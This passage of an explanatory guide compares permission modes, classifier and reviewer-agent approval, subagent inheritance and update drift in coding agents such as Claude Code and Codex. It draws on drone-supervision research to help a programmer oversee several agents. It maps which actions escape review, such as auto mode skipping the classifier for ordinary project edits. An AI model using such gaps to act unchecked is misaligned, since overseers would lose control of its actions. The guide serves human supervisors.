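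An editor that works with several companies' agents needs a common way to learn which mode each is in. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for communication between agents and the programs people use to run them, provides one. According to the protocol's *Session Modes* (July 2026), an agent can send the editor a list of its modes, with a name and short description for each, and identify the current one. The user can change the mode through the editor, and the agent can also change its own mode, for example after planning, and notify the editor.

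The protocol is replacing this with a more general list of settings. Agent Client Protocol's *Session Config Options* lists finishing planning and having to fall back to another model as common reasons for an agent to change a setting by itself. The value an agent reports must be the one it is using, so it is better evidence than a settings file that another setting may have overridden.

The standard covers how agents report their modes, but each agent's developer decides what the modes are and what to call them. One example in the documentation is a setting named "Brave Mode", which makes the agent skip confirmation prompts. In *vtcode-acp 0.98.7*, VT Code, another coding agent, uses the protocol's "Mode" setting to control whether the agent "answers, plans, or edits". An editor could show the programmer a "Mode" menu for both VT Code and Claude Code, but VT Code's menu would show what kind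 of work the agent was doing, and she would still need to find out when it asks for confirmation.

### The same word for different permissions

Several common terms mean different things in different products, and sometimes within one product. The table gives their meanings as of August and September 2026, except for the entry on the Codex "Auto" preset, which dates from May.

| Term | Where it appears | What it means |
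|---|---|---|
| `default` | Claude Code's settings files | Asks before most things except reading (Manual mode) |
| Default permissions | OpenAI's desktop app | Edits the project's files without asking |
| Auto mode | Claude Code | A classifier reviews most actions other than reading files and editing the project |
| Auto preset | Codex | Works freely in the project, and the user answers requests to go further |
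| Auto-review | Codex | Works freely in the project, and a second agent answers most requests to go further |
| Accept edits | Claude Code in a terminal | Edits and deletes project files without asking |
| Accept edits | Claude Code on the web | The web version's equivalent of `default` |
| `untrusted` | Codex's approval policy, until 20 August | Asked before any command that could change something |
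| `untrusted` | Codex's setting for a project folder | Ignores the project's own settings, and asks before every command unless a rule allows it |

Conversely, one arrangement can have several names. OpenAI's reviewing agent appears as "Approve for me" in the app's menu and "Auto-review" in its settings. It gained a command-line option, `--approve-for-me`, in August, according to *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026).

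Even people who write about these tools can misunderstand what a mode's name means. Enterprise DNA's *Claude Code's "Auto mode" is now the default* said Anthropic had turned on a feature that automatically chose a model for each task, and advised readers to check their bills. A reader who believed this would have watched her costs and had no reason to think the agent had stopped asking her for permission.

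A list of permissions should therefore describe what the agent does, such as "edits project files without asking", and include the product's name for the setting only to help the supervisor find it.

### Subagents, plans and refusals

When an agent starts a subagent, the programmer may be supervising a subagent whose permissions she never looked up. Claude Code's documentation is most detailed for auto mode. In that mode, a classifier reviews the task before the main agent delegates it, applies the same rules to the subagent's actions as to the main agent's, and reviews the subagent's whole history at the end. Auto mode ignores any permission mode set for the subagent itself. This implies that the subagent's own setting applies in at least some other modes, so the programmer should check whether it has one.

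In June 2026, Anthropic let Claude Code subagents start further subagents, with a limit of five levels for those running in the background, according to its *What's new*. Two weeks later, also in June, Claude Code began showing background subagents' permission requests in the main session instead of refusing them automatically. Someone who had learned in May that these subagents never ask for permission would have been wrong by July.

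Neither *Sandbox* nor *Auto-review* explains what Codex subagents inherit. According to the release notes collected in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, version 0.170.0, released on 18 November 2026, fixed a bug that made some child threads (separate conversations started by another conversation) lose their existing sandbox restrictions. OpenAI evidently intends child threads to keep those restrictions.

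Agents also differ in whether they announce what they will do. In plan mode, Claude Code presents a plan and waits. In auto mode, it has instructions to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the lack of a question doesn't mean the agent found everything clear. Codex users who want to discuss a plan before anything changes can switch the sandbox to `read-only`.

Claude Code and Codex respond differently when an action is refused. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, Claude tries an alternative, and after three blocks in a row Claude Code asks the user. When Codex's reviewer denies an action, Codex must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask. As of May 2026, three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. If agent C has run into trouble, the programmer should look for a waiting request if it runs in Claude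 Code, or an interrupted task if it runs in Codex. When a script runs Claude Code and nobody is there to answer, Claude skips the blocked action and continues with the rest.

Within two weeks, OpenAI changed how the Codex app handles interrupted chats after a crash. On 31 October, the app began asking users who reopened it after a crash whether to resume those chats or keep them paused. According to Releasebot, the 10 November version resumes eligible chats automatically. Someone who relied on being able to look around before any work restarted would now find the work already under way.

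### The permissions table for agents A, B and C

The programmer can fill in a table by replacing the three imaginary agents with real products. Agent A is Claude Code in Manual mode, with no allow rules and the sandbox off. Agent B is Codex in "Ask for approval" mode, with network access at its default setting, off. Agent C is Claude Code in auto mode, with the classifier's standard rules. The entries for A and C follow Anthropic's documentation of 23 September 2026, and those for B follow OpenAI's of May and September.

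| Action | A: Claude Code, Manual | B: Codex, "Ask for approval" | C: Claude Code, auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the project | Asks | Edits without asking, except in protected folders such as `.git` | Edits without asking; the classifier reviews only changes to protected files |
| Delete a file outside the workspace | Asks | Asks, but temporary folders such as `/tmp` count as part of the workspace | The classifier decides, and normally blocks permanent deletion of files that existed before the session |
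| Install a package | Asks | Asks if the installation needs the internet | The classifier decides, and normally allows packages that the project's files already list |
| Push to a remote repository (upload changes to a shared copy of the code) | Asks | Asks, because pushing needs the network | The classifier decides, and normally allows ordinary pushes to the project's own repository, including its main branch |
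| Start a subagent | Find out by trial | Find out by trial | The classifier reviews the task first |

Anthropic's page doesn't give enough detail to determine the last entry for A. Manual mode asks before most edits, commands and network use. Starting a subagent is none of these, although the subagent might later do all three.

No ranking from most to least cautious fits all the rows. C will push to the main branch without asking the programmer, and B won't. But B can clear out `/tmp` without asking, whereas C's classifier normally blocks deleting temporary files by a pattern such as "everything older than a week". If the programmer thinks of C as the freer agent, she will wrongly predict how it handles temporary files.

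The first row also changes the earlier example in which C rewrote part of the program while a reviewing model approved its requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, edits to ordinary project files skip the classifier, so neither the programmer nor the reviewing model would have checked the rewrite before C made it.

### When the list goes out of date

An entry can become wrong when the software updates, when the programmer changes her plan, model or interface, when she opens a different folder, or when a colleague edits the project's settings. It can also become wrong without any change on her computer, because Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its servers.

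A mode's behavior can change while its name stays the same. In June 2026, accept-edits mode began prompting the user before writing files that can run code, as Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* reports. Settings can also disappear. Crosley's *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026) reports that Codex 0.149.0 removed the `untrusted` approval policy on 20 August. Five days later, an example in OpenAI's documentation still recommended it.

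Codex won't start with a leftover `untrusted` setting, so users will notice that change. The obvious replacement is `on-request`, but if the agent can write to the project, `on-request` lets it run commands there without the approval they would have needed under `untrusted`. Users who make the switch may not realise that Codex now asks for approval less often.

Faults can make an entry wrong even when the documentation is current. Anthropic's *Changelog* records that in April 2026, version 2.1.113 fixed a fault that had let some commands run outside the sandbox without a prompt. In August, a fault in version 2.1.232 made auto mode on Windows repeatedly stop for approval of ordinary commands, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.233*. Until version 0.149.0, Codex could silently apply its current defaults to a resumed conversation instead of the permissions the user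 had set for it.

Checking every entry after every update isn't realistic. OpenAI published nine versions of Codex's command-line tool between 27 October and 18 November. Claude Code had reached version 2.1.335 by 3 December, according to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes*, while the newest version mentioned in Anthropic's September documentation is 2.1.261. It seems sensible to record a date and version number beside each entry, and to start rechecking with the entries for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting and pushing. For those actions, a deny or ask rule gives more protection than a correct table entry.

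### Checking an entry by trial

In a trial, the programmer tells the agent to perform a harmless version of the action and watches whether it asks for permission first. She should use a scratch project with dummy files and no passwords or keys, and the same version, interface and account as in her real work. She should also copy over the real project's settings and put the folder under version control, because Codex may otherwise start in `read-only`. Crosley tested Codex with an empty configuration, which is a good way to learn how the product behaves as shipped but leaves out any rules the programmer has added.

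Before the trial, she should check which mode the agent is in. In Codex, the `/status` command shows the active policy. Crosley also suggests resuming one older conversation, because it may carry permissions from before an update.

Each action needs a little preparation:

- For an edit, she can ask for a one-word change to a dummy file.
- For a deletion outside the workspace, she should create a dummy file in a separate folder before the session starts, because C's classifier treats files that existed beforehand differently. The folder shouldn't be in `/tmp`, which Codex counts as part of the workspace.
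- For an installation, she should try one small package that the project lists and one that it doesn't, since C may treat them differently.
- For a push, she needs a disposable private repository on a server. A second folder on her own computer wouldn't do, because B could reach it without the network. She should connect the repository before starting the session, because C's classifier trusts only the remote repositories it finds at the start.
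- For a subagent, she can ask the agent to delegate the one-word edit, then note whether a request appears before the subagent starts, before the edit, or not at all.

If a request appears, she knows the agent asks before taking that action, and she can decline the request. She should avoid any option that stops future prompts or switches the mode, because it would change the permissions she is testing. For Codex, OpenAI provides a command that runs a single program inside the sandbox without involving the agent, which is a safer way to test what the sandbox blocks.

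How much a single trial proves depends on what produced the result. If a fixed rule or the sandbox stopped the action, the same thing should happen next time, barring a fault or a change of settings. If C's classifier allowed it, the result is less certain to repeat, because the classifier is a model that takes the conversation into account and might decide differently about a similar action in another session. The programmer should record that result as "allowed once", with the date.

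## Choosing between one setting for all agents and a setting for each

Once the programmer knows what each agent does without asking, she has to decide whether to keep their settings different. Giving all three the same permissions would leave her only one set of rules to remember, but she would spend less time approving harmless actions if each agent's permissions suited its work and track record.

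Designers of control stations for unmanned aircraft face a similar choice about the level of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does itself. Miller (2013), in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, lists three options for an operator with several tasks: one level for all of them, a separate level for each, or a level fitted to the operator.

### Similar and mixed levels of automation

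The closest evidence comes from a series of simulator experiments that Calhoun, Ruff and colleagues ran at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, summarised in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013). Participants supervised several simulated aircraft. Several times in each mission, new image requests came in, and the participant had to assign them to aircraft and reroute the aircraft to carry them out. Participants also had other tasks, such as analysing the images.

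The researchers set the automation to low or high separately for assigning and for rerouting. At the low level, participants made more of the selections by hand, while at the high level the software carried out many of the steps. Two of the four combinations had similar levels (both low or both high), and two had mixed levels. Each task was at the high level in one similar combination and one mixed combination, so the amount of automation alone can't explain a difference between similar and mixed.

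On average, participants finished both tasks faster when the levels were similar. But they reported fairly low workload, which made the result hard to generalise. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which some tasks came up more often and some were harder. Participants again did better with similar levels, this time across several tasks.

Ruff and Calhoun interpret this as evidence of mode errors, as do Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*. Ruff and Calhoun warn that if designers fine-tune the level for each task to reduce workload, the loss of mode awareness could cancel out the benefit.

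A third experiment varied the reliability of the automation on both tasks and required participants to inspect each route on a map. Ruff and Calhoun report that the level of automation on one task again affected performance on others. This is a weaker finding than one showing that similar levels are better. A further experiment with 12 participants, mainly about personality, produced performance results similar to the earlier ones.

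It is hard to say how much weight a supervisor should give these results, because Ruff and Calhoun report the direction of the differences but not their size, and they don't say how many people took part in the first three experiments. A supervisor could reasonably ignore the problem if mixed levels slowed an operator by two seconds per task, but not if they added twenty seconds or led to serious errors.

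The explanation is also less certain than the result. Ruff and Calhoun infer the loss of mode awareness from participants' performance, but mixed levels could slow people down even if they always knew which level was active, because they have to alternate between doing steps by hand and checking steps the software has done. Porat and colleagues cite research showing that people respond more slowly and less accurately when they switch between sources of information than when they do one type of task. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask participants which level is active, or count the actions that would have been right at the other level. The difference matters to the programmer because switching between levels would waste some of her time, while being wrong about which level is active could cause her to lose a folder.

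### From tasks to agents

The main limit of these experiments is that the levels differed between tasks, not between vehicles. No participant had to remember that one aircraft would reroute itself while another would wait for approval, so applying the result to agents A, B and C is an inference. Other research on unmanned vehicles doesn't easily supply the missing evidence. *The Impact of Heterogeneity on Operator Performance in Future Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (2014) reports that studies of one person controlling several vehicles had generally used vehicles of the same kind.

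The effect may be weaker with agents. In the simulator, the second task followed directly from the first, because the new routes depended on which aircraft had which request. If A is writing documentation while B fixes an unrelated bug, the programmer can finish thinking about one before she turns to the other. The work would be more like the simulator's if A had to build on whatever B had just written.

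But there is also reason to expect a stronger effect. Assigning requests and planning routes are visibly different jobs, so participants had a reminder of which automation they were dealing with. Agents A and C are both Claude Code, and the programmer may give them the same kind of work in identical windows. She then can't tell from the work which one will ask before editing.

Ruff and Calhoun also do not say how much two levels must differ to cause trouble, or what makes a level on one task equal to a level on another. People supervising agents have the same difficulty, since B and C have similar settings for project edits but not for pushes.

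### How one agent's mistakes affect trust in the others

A supervisor may treat her agents alike even if their settings differ, because she may trust them as one unit (system-wide trust) instead of judging each by its own reliability (component-specific trust). Keller and Rice found system-wide trust in simple tasks such as judging gauges with two automated aids. People tended to treat the two aids as a unit when only one was perfectly reliable.

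*Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) looked for the same effect in a more realistic setting. Participants supervised four simulated aircraft, each with a recognition system that labelled targets as enemy or friendly. When one system was inaccurate and participants had information about performance, they rated the other three as less trustworthy, even though these were always right. They also checked the labels more often, spent longer checking and were less accurate.

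Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, gives a fuller account of what is probably the same experiment, with 161 students in four groups. All four aircraft were always right in two of the groups, while one aircraft was right only 70% of the time in the other two. One group of each kind learned the accuracy of each aircraft beforehand and received feedback after every response, while the other received neither. Participants could look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking.

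Without the information, participants who had an inaccurate aircraft trusted all four about equally and checked them about equally often. With it, their trust ratings came closer to each aircraft's real accuracy, but they identified targets only slightly more accurately. Shaw concludes that information helped people judge the aircraft separately but didn't improve performance. Shaw reports a similar outcome in earlier experiments with simple aids, where people were more accurate when told how reliable the aids were, but system-wide trust remained the dominant strategy.

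The two accounts seem to conflict on whether information helped, but they may rest on different comparisons. Both would be correct if informed participants trusted the three accurate aircraft more than the inaccurate one, but less than they would have in a group with no inaccurate aircraft.

People usually describe the effect as one bad machine lowering trust in the others, but the uninformed group also had the opposite problem. They checked the inaccurate aircraft no more than the rest, so some of their checking went to machines that didn't need it. A programmer with three agents and a vague sense that "they're mostly fine" could do the same. Her situation is closer to the uninformed group's, because nobody tells her that one agent is right 70% of the time, and she may not discover a bad edit until days later.

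If she sets each agent's permissions by feel, they may not match the agents' reliability, because her feelings about one agent are likely to affect her feelings about the others. After one bad push by C, for example, she might put B on a tighter setting as well. She would do better to keep a short record of each agent's mistakes and how long each took to fix.

However, once she has chosen the settings from such a record, they can make up for some of her inconsistency. Shaw's informed participants knew which aircraft to doubt but gained little from this, perhaps because they still had to decide each time whether to look. If the unreliable agent has to ask and the reliable one doesn't, the software makes that decision for her. No one in the experiment had such a setting, so this benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

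Some system-wide trust is also reasonable. In the experiment, the fault in one aircraft had no bearing on the other three. But agents A and C are the same product and may use the same model, so a mistake by C is some evidence that A would make it too. It is weaker evidence about B, which comes from another company. Shaw suggests that people might judge different kinds of machines more separately, but the experiment didn't test this.

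### When different settings are worth the trouble

Agents differ in how often they make mistakes, what they can access and how much harm a mistake would do, and a single setting can't account for these differences. If the setting is strict enough for an agent that can change a live database, an agent that tidies documentation will keep asking for approval to fix punctuation. A setting that suits the documentation agent gives the database agent too much freedom.

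Suppose, as a made-up example, that two agents each make 100 edits a week. The programmer takes one minute to review an edit and 30 minutes to repair a bad one that she didn't review. The first agent makes one bad edit a week and the second makes ten. Assume, generously, that she catches every bad edit she reviews and that rejecting it takes no extra time. The table shows the minutes she spends each week.

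| Setting | Reliable agent | Unreliable agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ask before every edit | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Neither asks | 30 | 300 | 330 |
| Only the unreliable agent asks | 30 | 100 | 130 |

Different settings save her 70 minutes a week compared with the better of the two uniform settings, but they can also cause mistakes through negative transfer between the two agents. If she loses more than 70 minutes a week to these mistakes, she should let both agents ask. She can't look up how often supervisors make them, but she can see that a small saving isn't worth a complicated arrangement.

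The example also gives a rule for when an agent should ask. A review saves time on average if the chance of a bad edit is greater than the review time divided by the repair time, which here is 1 in 30. For an action that would take 50 hours to put right, the threshold falls to 1 in 3,000.

Many people would want to relax an agent's approval requirements once it has proved reliable. How long that takes depends on the error rate they will accept. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 30 of an agent's edits are bad, the programmer needs to see about 90 edits with no bad ones. To be as confident that fewer than 1 in 3,000 are bad, she needs to see about 9,000. These figures assume that the edits are alike and independent of one another, and that the agent doesn't change.

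She could collect 90 edits in a few days, but she will probably never see one agent make 9,000 important deletions, and certainly not before the next software update. So she can reasonably give each agent a setting for ordinary edits based on its own record. For the most damaging actions, no agent's record will be long enough to distinguish it from the others, so she may as well have them all ask first.

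Another set of experiments by Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues gives some reason for caution about relaxing settings step by step, because settings can drift towards more autonomy. The software raised the level of automation on an image analysis task when the participant's performance fell and lowered it when performance was good. In the first version, it raised the level more often than it lowered it. Performance tended to be better at the high level because the automation was helping, so performance rarely met the conditions for a change, and participants stayed at a level where they were more likely to become complacent. The researchers then made it easier for the level to go down than up, which helped keep participants at a lower level.

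A supervisor of agents could get stuck for a different reason. When an agent stops asking for approval, she sees fewer of its mistakes, so its record looks better than its actual work. The same remedy makes sense: she should require approval again after one serious mistake, and remove it only after a long run of good work. She would also need to keep checking a sample of the actions the agent takes without approval, or she would have no record to judge it by.

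Each change of setting can cause mode confusion. In her thesis, Miller compared two ways of triggering changes in the level of automation. One gave more weight to a participant's performance on high-priority tasks, and the other treated all tasks equally. Overall performance didn't differ significantly, but participants with the priority-based version were less surprised by what the automation did and thought the changes matched their performance better. This suggests changes are easier to follow when they fit the person's sense of what matters. A programmer who relaxes B's permissions after a long run of good edits is more likely to remember doing it than one who approves a prompt just to save time.

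**The supervisor may not be a good judge.** Ruff and Calhoun also describe an experiment in which participants could choose the level of automation for the image task. Highly extraverted participants chose the highest level, at which the software acted unless they vetoed its recommendation, while less extraverted participants chose a medium level, at which it needed their consent. They all used the same software, so its reliability can't explain the difference. When a supervisor sets her agents' permissions by instinct, her choices may depend more on her personality than on how reliable the agents are.

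Controlling the level themselves also made participants slightly slower at analysing images than letting the software adjust it, but slightly better at a separate task of noticing changes. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that making the choice may have kept them more alert. This supports having the programmer set the permissions herself, but not having her adjust them all day.

### One approval policy for several coding agents

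*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of a common policy. PegasusAI Studio is a website for building and running scientific workflows, which are sets of linked computing jobs, on shared computers. Its users can work with five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Each agent has its own permission system, but the Studio configures them all with an approval policy for actions that change something.

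The policy sorts actions by what they could affect. An agent can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because that could change the agent's own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a workflow to the shared computers, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

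A uniform policy can be stricter about some actions than others. A scientist who switches from Claude Code to Codex in the Studio still has to know that editing a workflow file and submitting a workflow have different rules, but those rules are the same for both agents. That removes the conditions for negative transfer between agents, at least for these actions. The policy isn't completely uniform, because users can choose whether routine commands need confirmation.

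Thareja and colleagues describe three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes, which the user applies. At "approve", the default, it works under the policy above. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. They haven't moved any kind of action to autopilot, on the principle that "autonomy must follow evidence". For example, they want evidence that agents can reliably resubmit repaired workflows without human correction before they let agents do so unattended.

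To collect it, the Studio records each failed run, including whether the user asked the agent for help and how the next run ended. It then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. Thareja and colleagues had no answers to analyse when they wrote their paper. They also discuss giving more freedom to a class of actions, rather than relaxing one agent's permissions at a time. Applying that change to all five agents would keep the rules uniform, but it would give an unreliable agent the same freedom as a reliable one.

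The Studio's case studies show that people can get work done under the policy. In one, a workflow for reconstructing images of a black hole failed twice. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt the missing software packages and resubmitted the workflow, and all 55 jobs succeeded less than an hour after the first failure. But the Studio's users so far have mainly been its developers and collaborators who already know the underlying system. Thareja and colleagues also made no controlled comparison, so it isn't known whether the Studio's users make fewer mode errors than people whose agents follow different rules.

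Keeping a common policy consistent across products also takes work. The Studio's developers once maintained two copies of the instructions they gave to agents, and the copies drifted apart until one had instructions for Docker and the other for Apptainer, a different tool for packaging software. They now keep one master copy and use a small program for each agent to convert it to the right format. Approval rules could drift apart in the same way. A programmer who edits Claude Code's settings and means to edit Codex's later may end up with two policies while believing she has one.

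### Compromises for agents A, B and C

There are at least three compromises between giving all agents the same setting and giving each its own, and the programmer can combine them.

**A shared minimum rule.** She could leave the three settings as they are but require every agent to ask before doing anything she couldn't undo. Of the compromises, this one has the clearest support from the arithmetic above. If she forgets which agent she is talking to, it will still ask before taking an irreversible action, which is where her mistake would do the most damage.

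The rule would change little for A, which already asks before most actions. For C, she would add a rule that forces a prompt before every push. B asks before pushing as long as its network access is off, but it can delete anything in the project folder. The simplest solution is to keep irreplaceable files, such as her test data, in a separate folder that B can't write to without asking. She could also back them up, so that deletions could be undone and B wouldn't need to ask first.

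The main drawback is that C will now stop at its first push and wait for her, although she chose its setting so that it could work while she was away. If that happens every night, she will be tempted to remove the rule. She could instead let C finish its work on a private copy of the code and push everything in the morning.

A minimum rule can also mislead her if it has exceptions. Suppose all three agents ask before deleting files outside the project. After a few weeks she may remember this as "they ask before deleting", which is wrong for B and would lead to the same mistake as in the original example. The rule should be short enough to remember exactly, even if the agents sometimes ask when they don't need to.

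She could define two or three named classes, such as "asks before editing" and "edits the project, asks before anything else", and put every agent in one of them. She would then have to learn the rules for each class only once, however many agents she had.

With three agents, three classes would not help the programmer, so she would need to use two. A could stay in the first class, and B and C could share the second. C would have to leave auto mode, and its requests would go to her instead of the reviewing model. She would lose the only agent that could run for long without her, but B and C would now handle pushes the same way.

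She would also have to make sure that the agents in a class behave alike. Claude Code and Codex don't offer identical settings, and Ruff and Calhoun's question of what makes two levels equal has no general answer. B might run a routine command that C stops to ask about. Once the two share a class name, she may stop looking for such differences. She should run the same trial actions on every agent in a class, repeat them after major updates, and move an agent out of the class if it fails on anything important.

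Classes also tend to multiply, because some agent will always need "the second class, but with network access". If the supervisor makes an exception each time, she will soon be back to a separate setting for each agent, and the class names will no longer be accurate.

**Grouping work by setting.** She could also keep the settings different but work with one kind of agent at a time. She might spend an hour on the agents that edit freely, then turn to A. This requires no change to any agent's permissions. It is also the closest option to what the Air Force experiments tested, since participants did better when consecutive tasks had similar levels of automation.

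Grouping reduces the number of switches, but it may make each one riskier. In the original example, the programmer formed a habit during a whole morning with A and carried it over to B. The experiments don't show how long a habit lasts after a switch, or whether an hour with one setting creates a stronger habit than five minutes.

The order in which she works with the agents probably matters. If she starts with B and C, she gets used to giving complete instructions, since she won't see each edit before it happens. When she moves on to A, that habit only means a little extra typing, and her worst mistake is likely to be forgetting that A is waiting for an approval. Starting with A gets her used to giving rough instructions, which is dangerous with B. She should therefore work with the freer agents first where she can, and reread her first instruction whenever she moves from A back to one of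 the others.

Grouping makes some agents wait. A may sit idle for an hour because its request came during the time set aside for B and C. Long tasks also won't fit neatly into her schedule, so C may still be working when she turns to A. Grouping is most useful when she is assigning work and can choose the order, and least useful when several agents need an answer at once.

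## Deciding how many agents one person can supervise

The number of agents the programmer runs largely determines how often several need an answer at once. Each extra agent also gives her more permissions to remember and lengthens the time between her visits to the others, so she has more time to forget what they are allowed to do. Researchers who study robots and unmanned aircraft have tried to calculate how many machines one person can supervise effectively, a number they call fan-out.

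### The estimate for identical agents

The calculation uses neglect time, which is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the supervisor must attend to it before she can leave it again. Olsen and Wood proposed the formula for robots in 2003, and *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) explains the reasoning behind it.

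A supervisor with one robot attends to it, has nothing to do until its neglect time runs out, and then attends to it again. She could spend the free time on other robots. The number of interactions that fit into it is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, and the original robot adds one more:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If identical coding agents each work for ten minutes and then need two minutes of attention, the programmer can visit five others while the first one works, so the fan-out is six.

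This is an upper limit for an ideal supervisor. It assumes that no two agents need her at once, that she is never idle while one is waiting, and that she always goes to the one that needs her. Six such agents would take up all of her time.

### What waiting does to the estimate

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula for the time that vehicles spend waiting for their operator. This happens in three ways:

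- A vehicle waits during an interaction, while the operator works out what is wrong and enters a solution.
- It waits in a queue when the operator is busy with another vehicle.
- It waits unnoticed when the operator doesn't realise that it needs attention.

Interaction time already covers the waiting that happens during an interaction, so the corrected formula adds only queues and unnoticed needs:

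fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the coding agents in the example also wait for three minutes before each visit, the fan-out falls from six to three.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people to supervise four identical simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew preplanned routes, and participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each participant did two half-hour sessions, with seven such changes in the easier one and 13 in the harder one. Each used one of four versions of the software, which ranged from a plain table of times to management by exception, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

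In the harder session, including waiting time cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The drop was 36% under management by exception, so waiting remained a problem even when the machine needed few commands. Most of the waiting occurred because participants didn't notice that an aircraft needed attention, which accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. For example, some participants forgot to fire on a target and left an aircraft circling.

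More help from the software didn't always reduce waiting. One version predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Participants who had it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the aircraft. In the harder session, their queues were longer than those of participants who had only a timeline.

Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell also warn against applying them to other kinds of work. The finding about unnoticed needs is probably the most useful for a supervisor of agents, because mode confusion causes this kind of waiting. If the programmer believes that agent A is working when it is waiting for her approval, A waits longer and she can supervise fewer agents.

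### Adding up attention in a mixed group

The formula takes only one neglect time and one interaction time, so it doesn't work for a group of agents whose times differ. Suppose A, which asks before every edit, needs one minute of attention after every three minutes of work, B needs two minutes after every ten, and C needs five minutes after every 40. The formula gives a fan-out of four for agents like A, six for agents like B and nine for agents like C, but the programmer wants to know whether she can supervise one of each.

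Averaging the times gives a fan-out that is too high. The average interaction time is about 2.7 minutes and the average neglect time is about 17.7 minutes, so the fan-out comes to 7.6. This happens because C's long neglect time dominates the average, while A keeps interrupting the supervisor.

It works better to calculate how much of the programmer's time each agent takes and add up the results. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, note that neglect time and interaction time can be used to estimate this for a single vehicle. An agent's share of her attention is:

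share = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

An agent with a fan-out of six takes a sixth of the supervisor's time, so she can supervise six such agents. For identical agents, this gives the same answer as the simple formula.

The last column of the table adds two minutes of interaction time to every visit for the supervisor to recall what the agent was doing and which mode it is in.

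| Agent | Interaction time | Neglect time | Share of attention | Share with two minutes of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 25% | 50% |
| B | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 17% | 29% |
| C | 5 minutes | 40 minutes | 11% | 15% |
| Total | | | 53% | 93% |

(The last column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Recall time cuts the programmer's free time from nearly half her day to almost none. Most of that recall time goes to A, which she visits so often that she spends more time remembering where it was than answering it.

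Her performance would suffer well before she was busy 100% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, she would reach 70% with about 40 seconds of recall per visit. Even at 53%, agents will sometimes have to wait for her. If C finishes at a random moment, there is roughly a 40% chance that she is busy with A or B.

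Nobody knows how long recall takes. Cummings and Mitchell tried to separate it from the rest of the interaction but couldn't, because cursor movements don't show when a person has understood the situation. Recall may well take longer when the agents follow different rules, which would fit the Air Force experiments in which people did better with similar levels of automation. The programmer can also skip recall by answering each request without checking which agent she is talking to. That gets her back to 53%, but it makes her much more likely to treat B as though it were A. This is probably the main way that having too many agents leads to mode errors.

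She will have to measure the times herself, because she can't work them out from an agent's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Mixed teams of vehicles

Nehme and Cummings used a computer simulation, with no human participants, to compare a team of three identical vehicles with three mixed teams. Every vehicle needed ten seconds of attention per visit, but the neglect times varied. The attention shares in the table come from applying the sum above to the simulation's settings.

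| Team | Neglect times in seconds | Total share of attention | Result compared with the identical team |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 60, 60, 60 | 43% | |
| One vehicle needs more attention | 30, 60, 60 | 54% | Operator busier, performance worse |
| One vehicle needs less attention | 60, 60, 120 | 36% | Operator less busy, performance similar or better |
| All different | 30, 60, 120 | 47% | Operator busier, performance worse |

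Mixed teams therefore did better than teams of identical vehicles only when the odd vehicle needed less attention than the one it replaced and the simulated operator micromanaged, visiting vehicles more often than necessary. When the operator visited vehicles just when they needed it, the time saved roughly equaled the time lost switching between different kinds of vehicle. Micromanaging still made the operator busier in every team, and performance usually fell.

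Nehme and Cummings attribute the all-different team's poor result to switching costs because, they say, its average neglect time was the same as the identical team's. But their settings give the all-different team an average of 70 seconds, compared with 60 for the identical team. Even so, the all-different team needs more attention, because the vehicle with a long neglect time doesn't make up for the one with a short neglect time. Switching costs may also have contributed, but the simulation can't show how large they are in real life, because Nehme and Cummings chose their size when they built the model.

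Later work compared models of this kind with real people. *The Impact of Heterogeneity on Operator Performance in Future Unmanned Vehicle Systems* used an experimental case study, and Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, used data from online experiments. Nehme's model predicted that vehicles would wait longer on average once the variation in how long the operator spends on each vehicle exceeded 40%. This makes sense because a one-minute request can wait behind a five-minute one. The programmer's agents need visits of one, two and five minutes, so their variation is probably above 40%.

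### One, three and five aircraft per pilot

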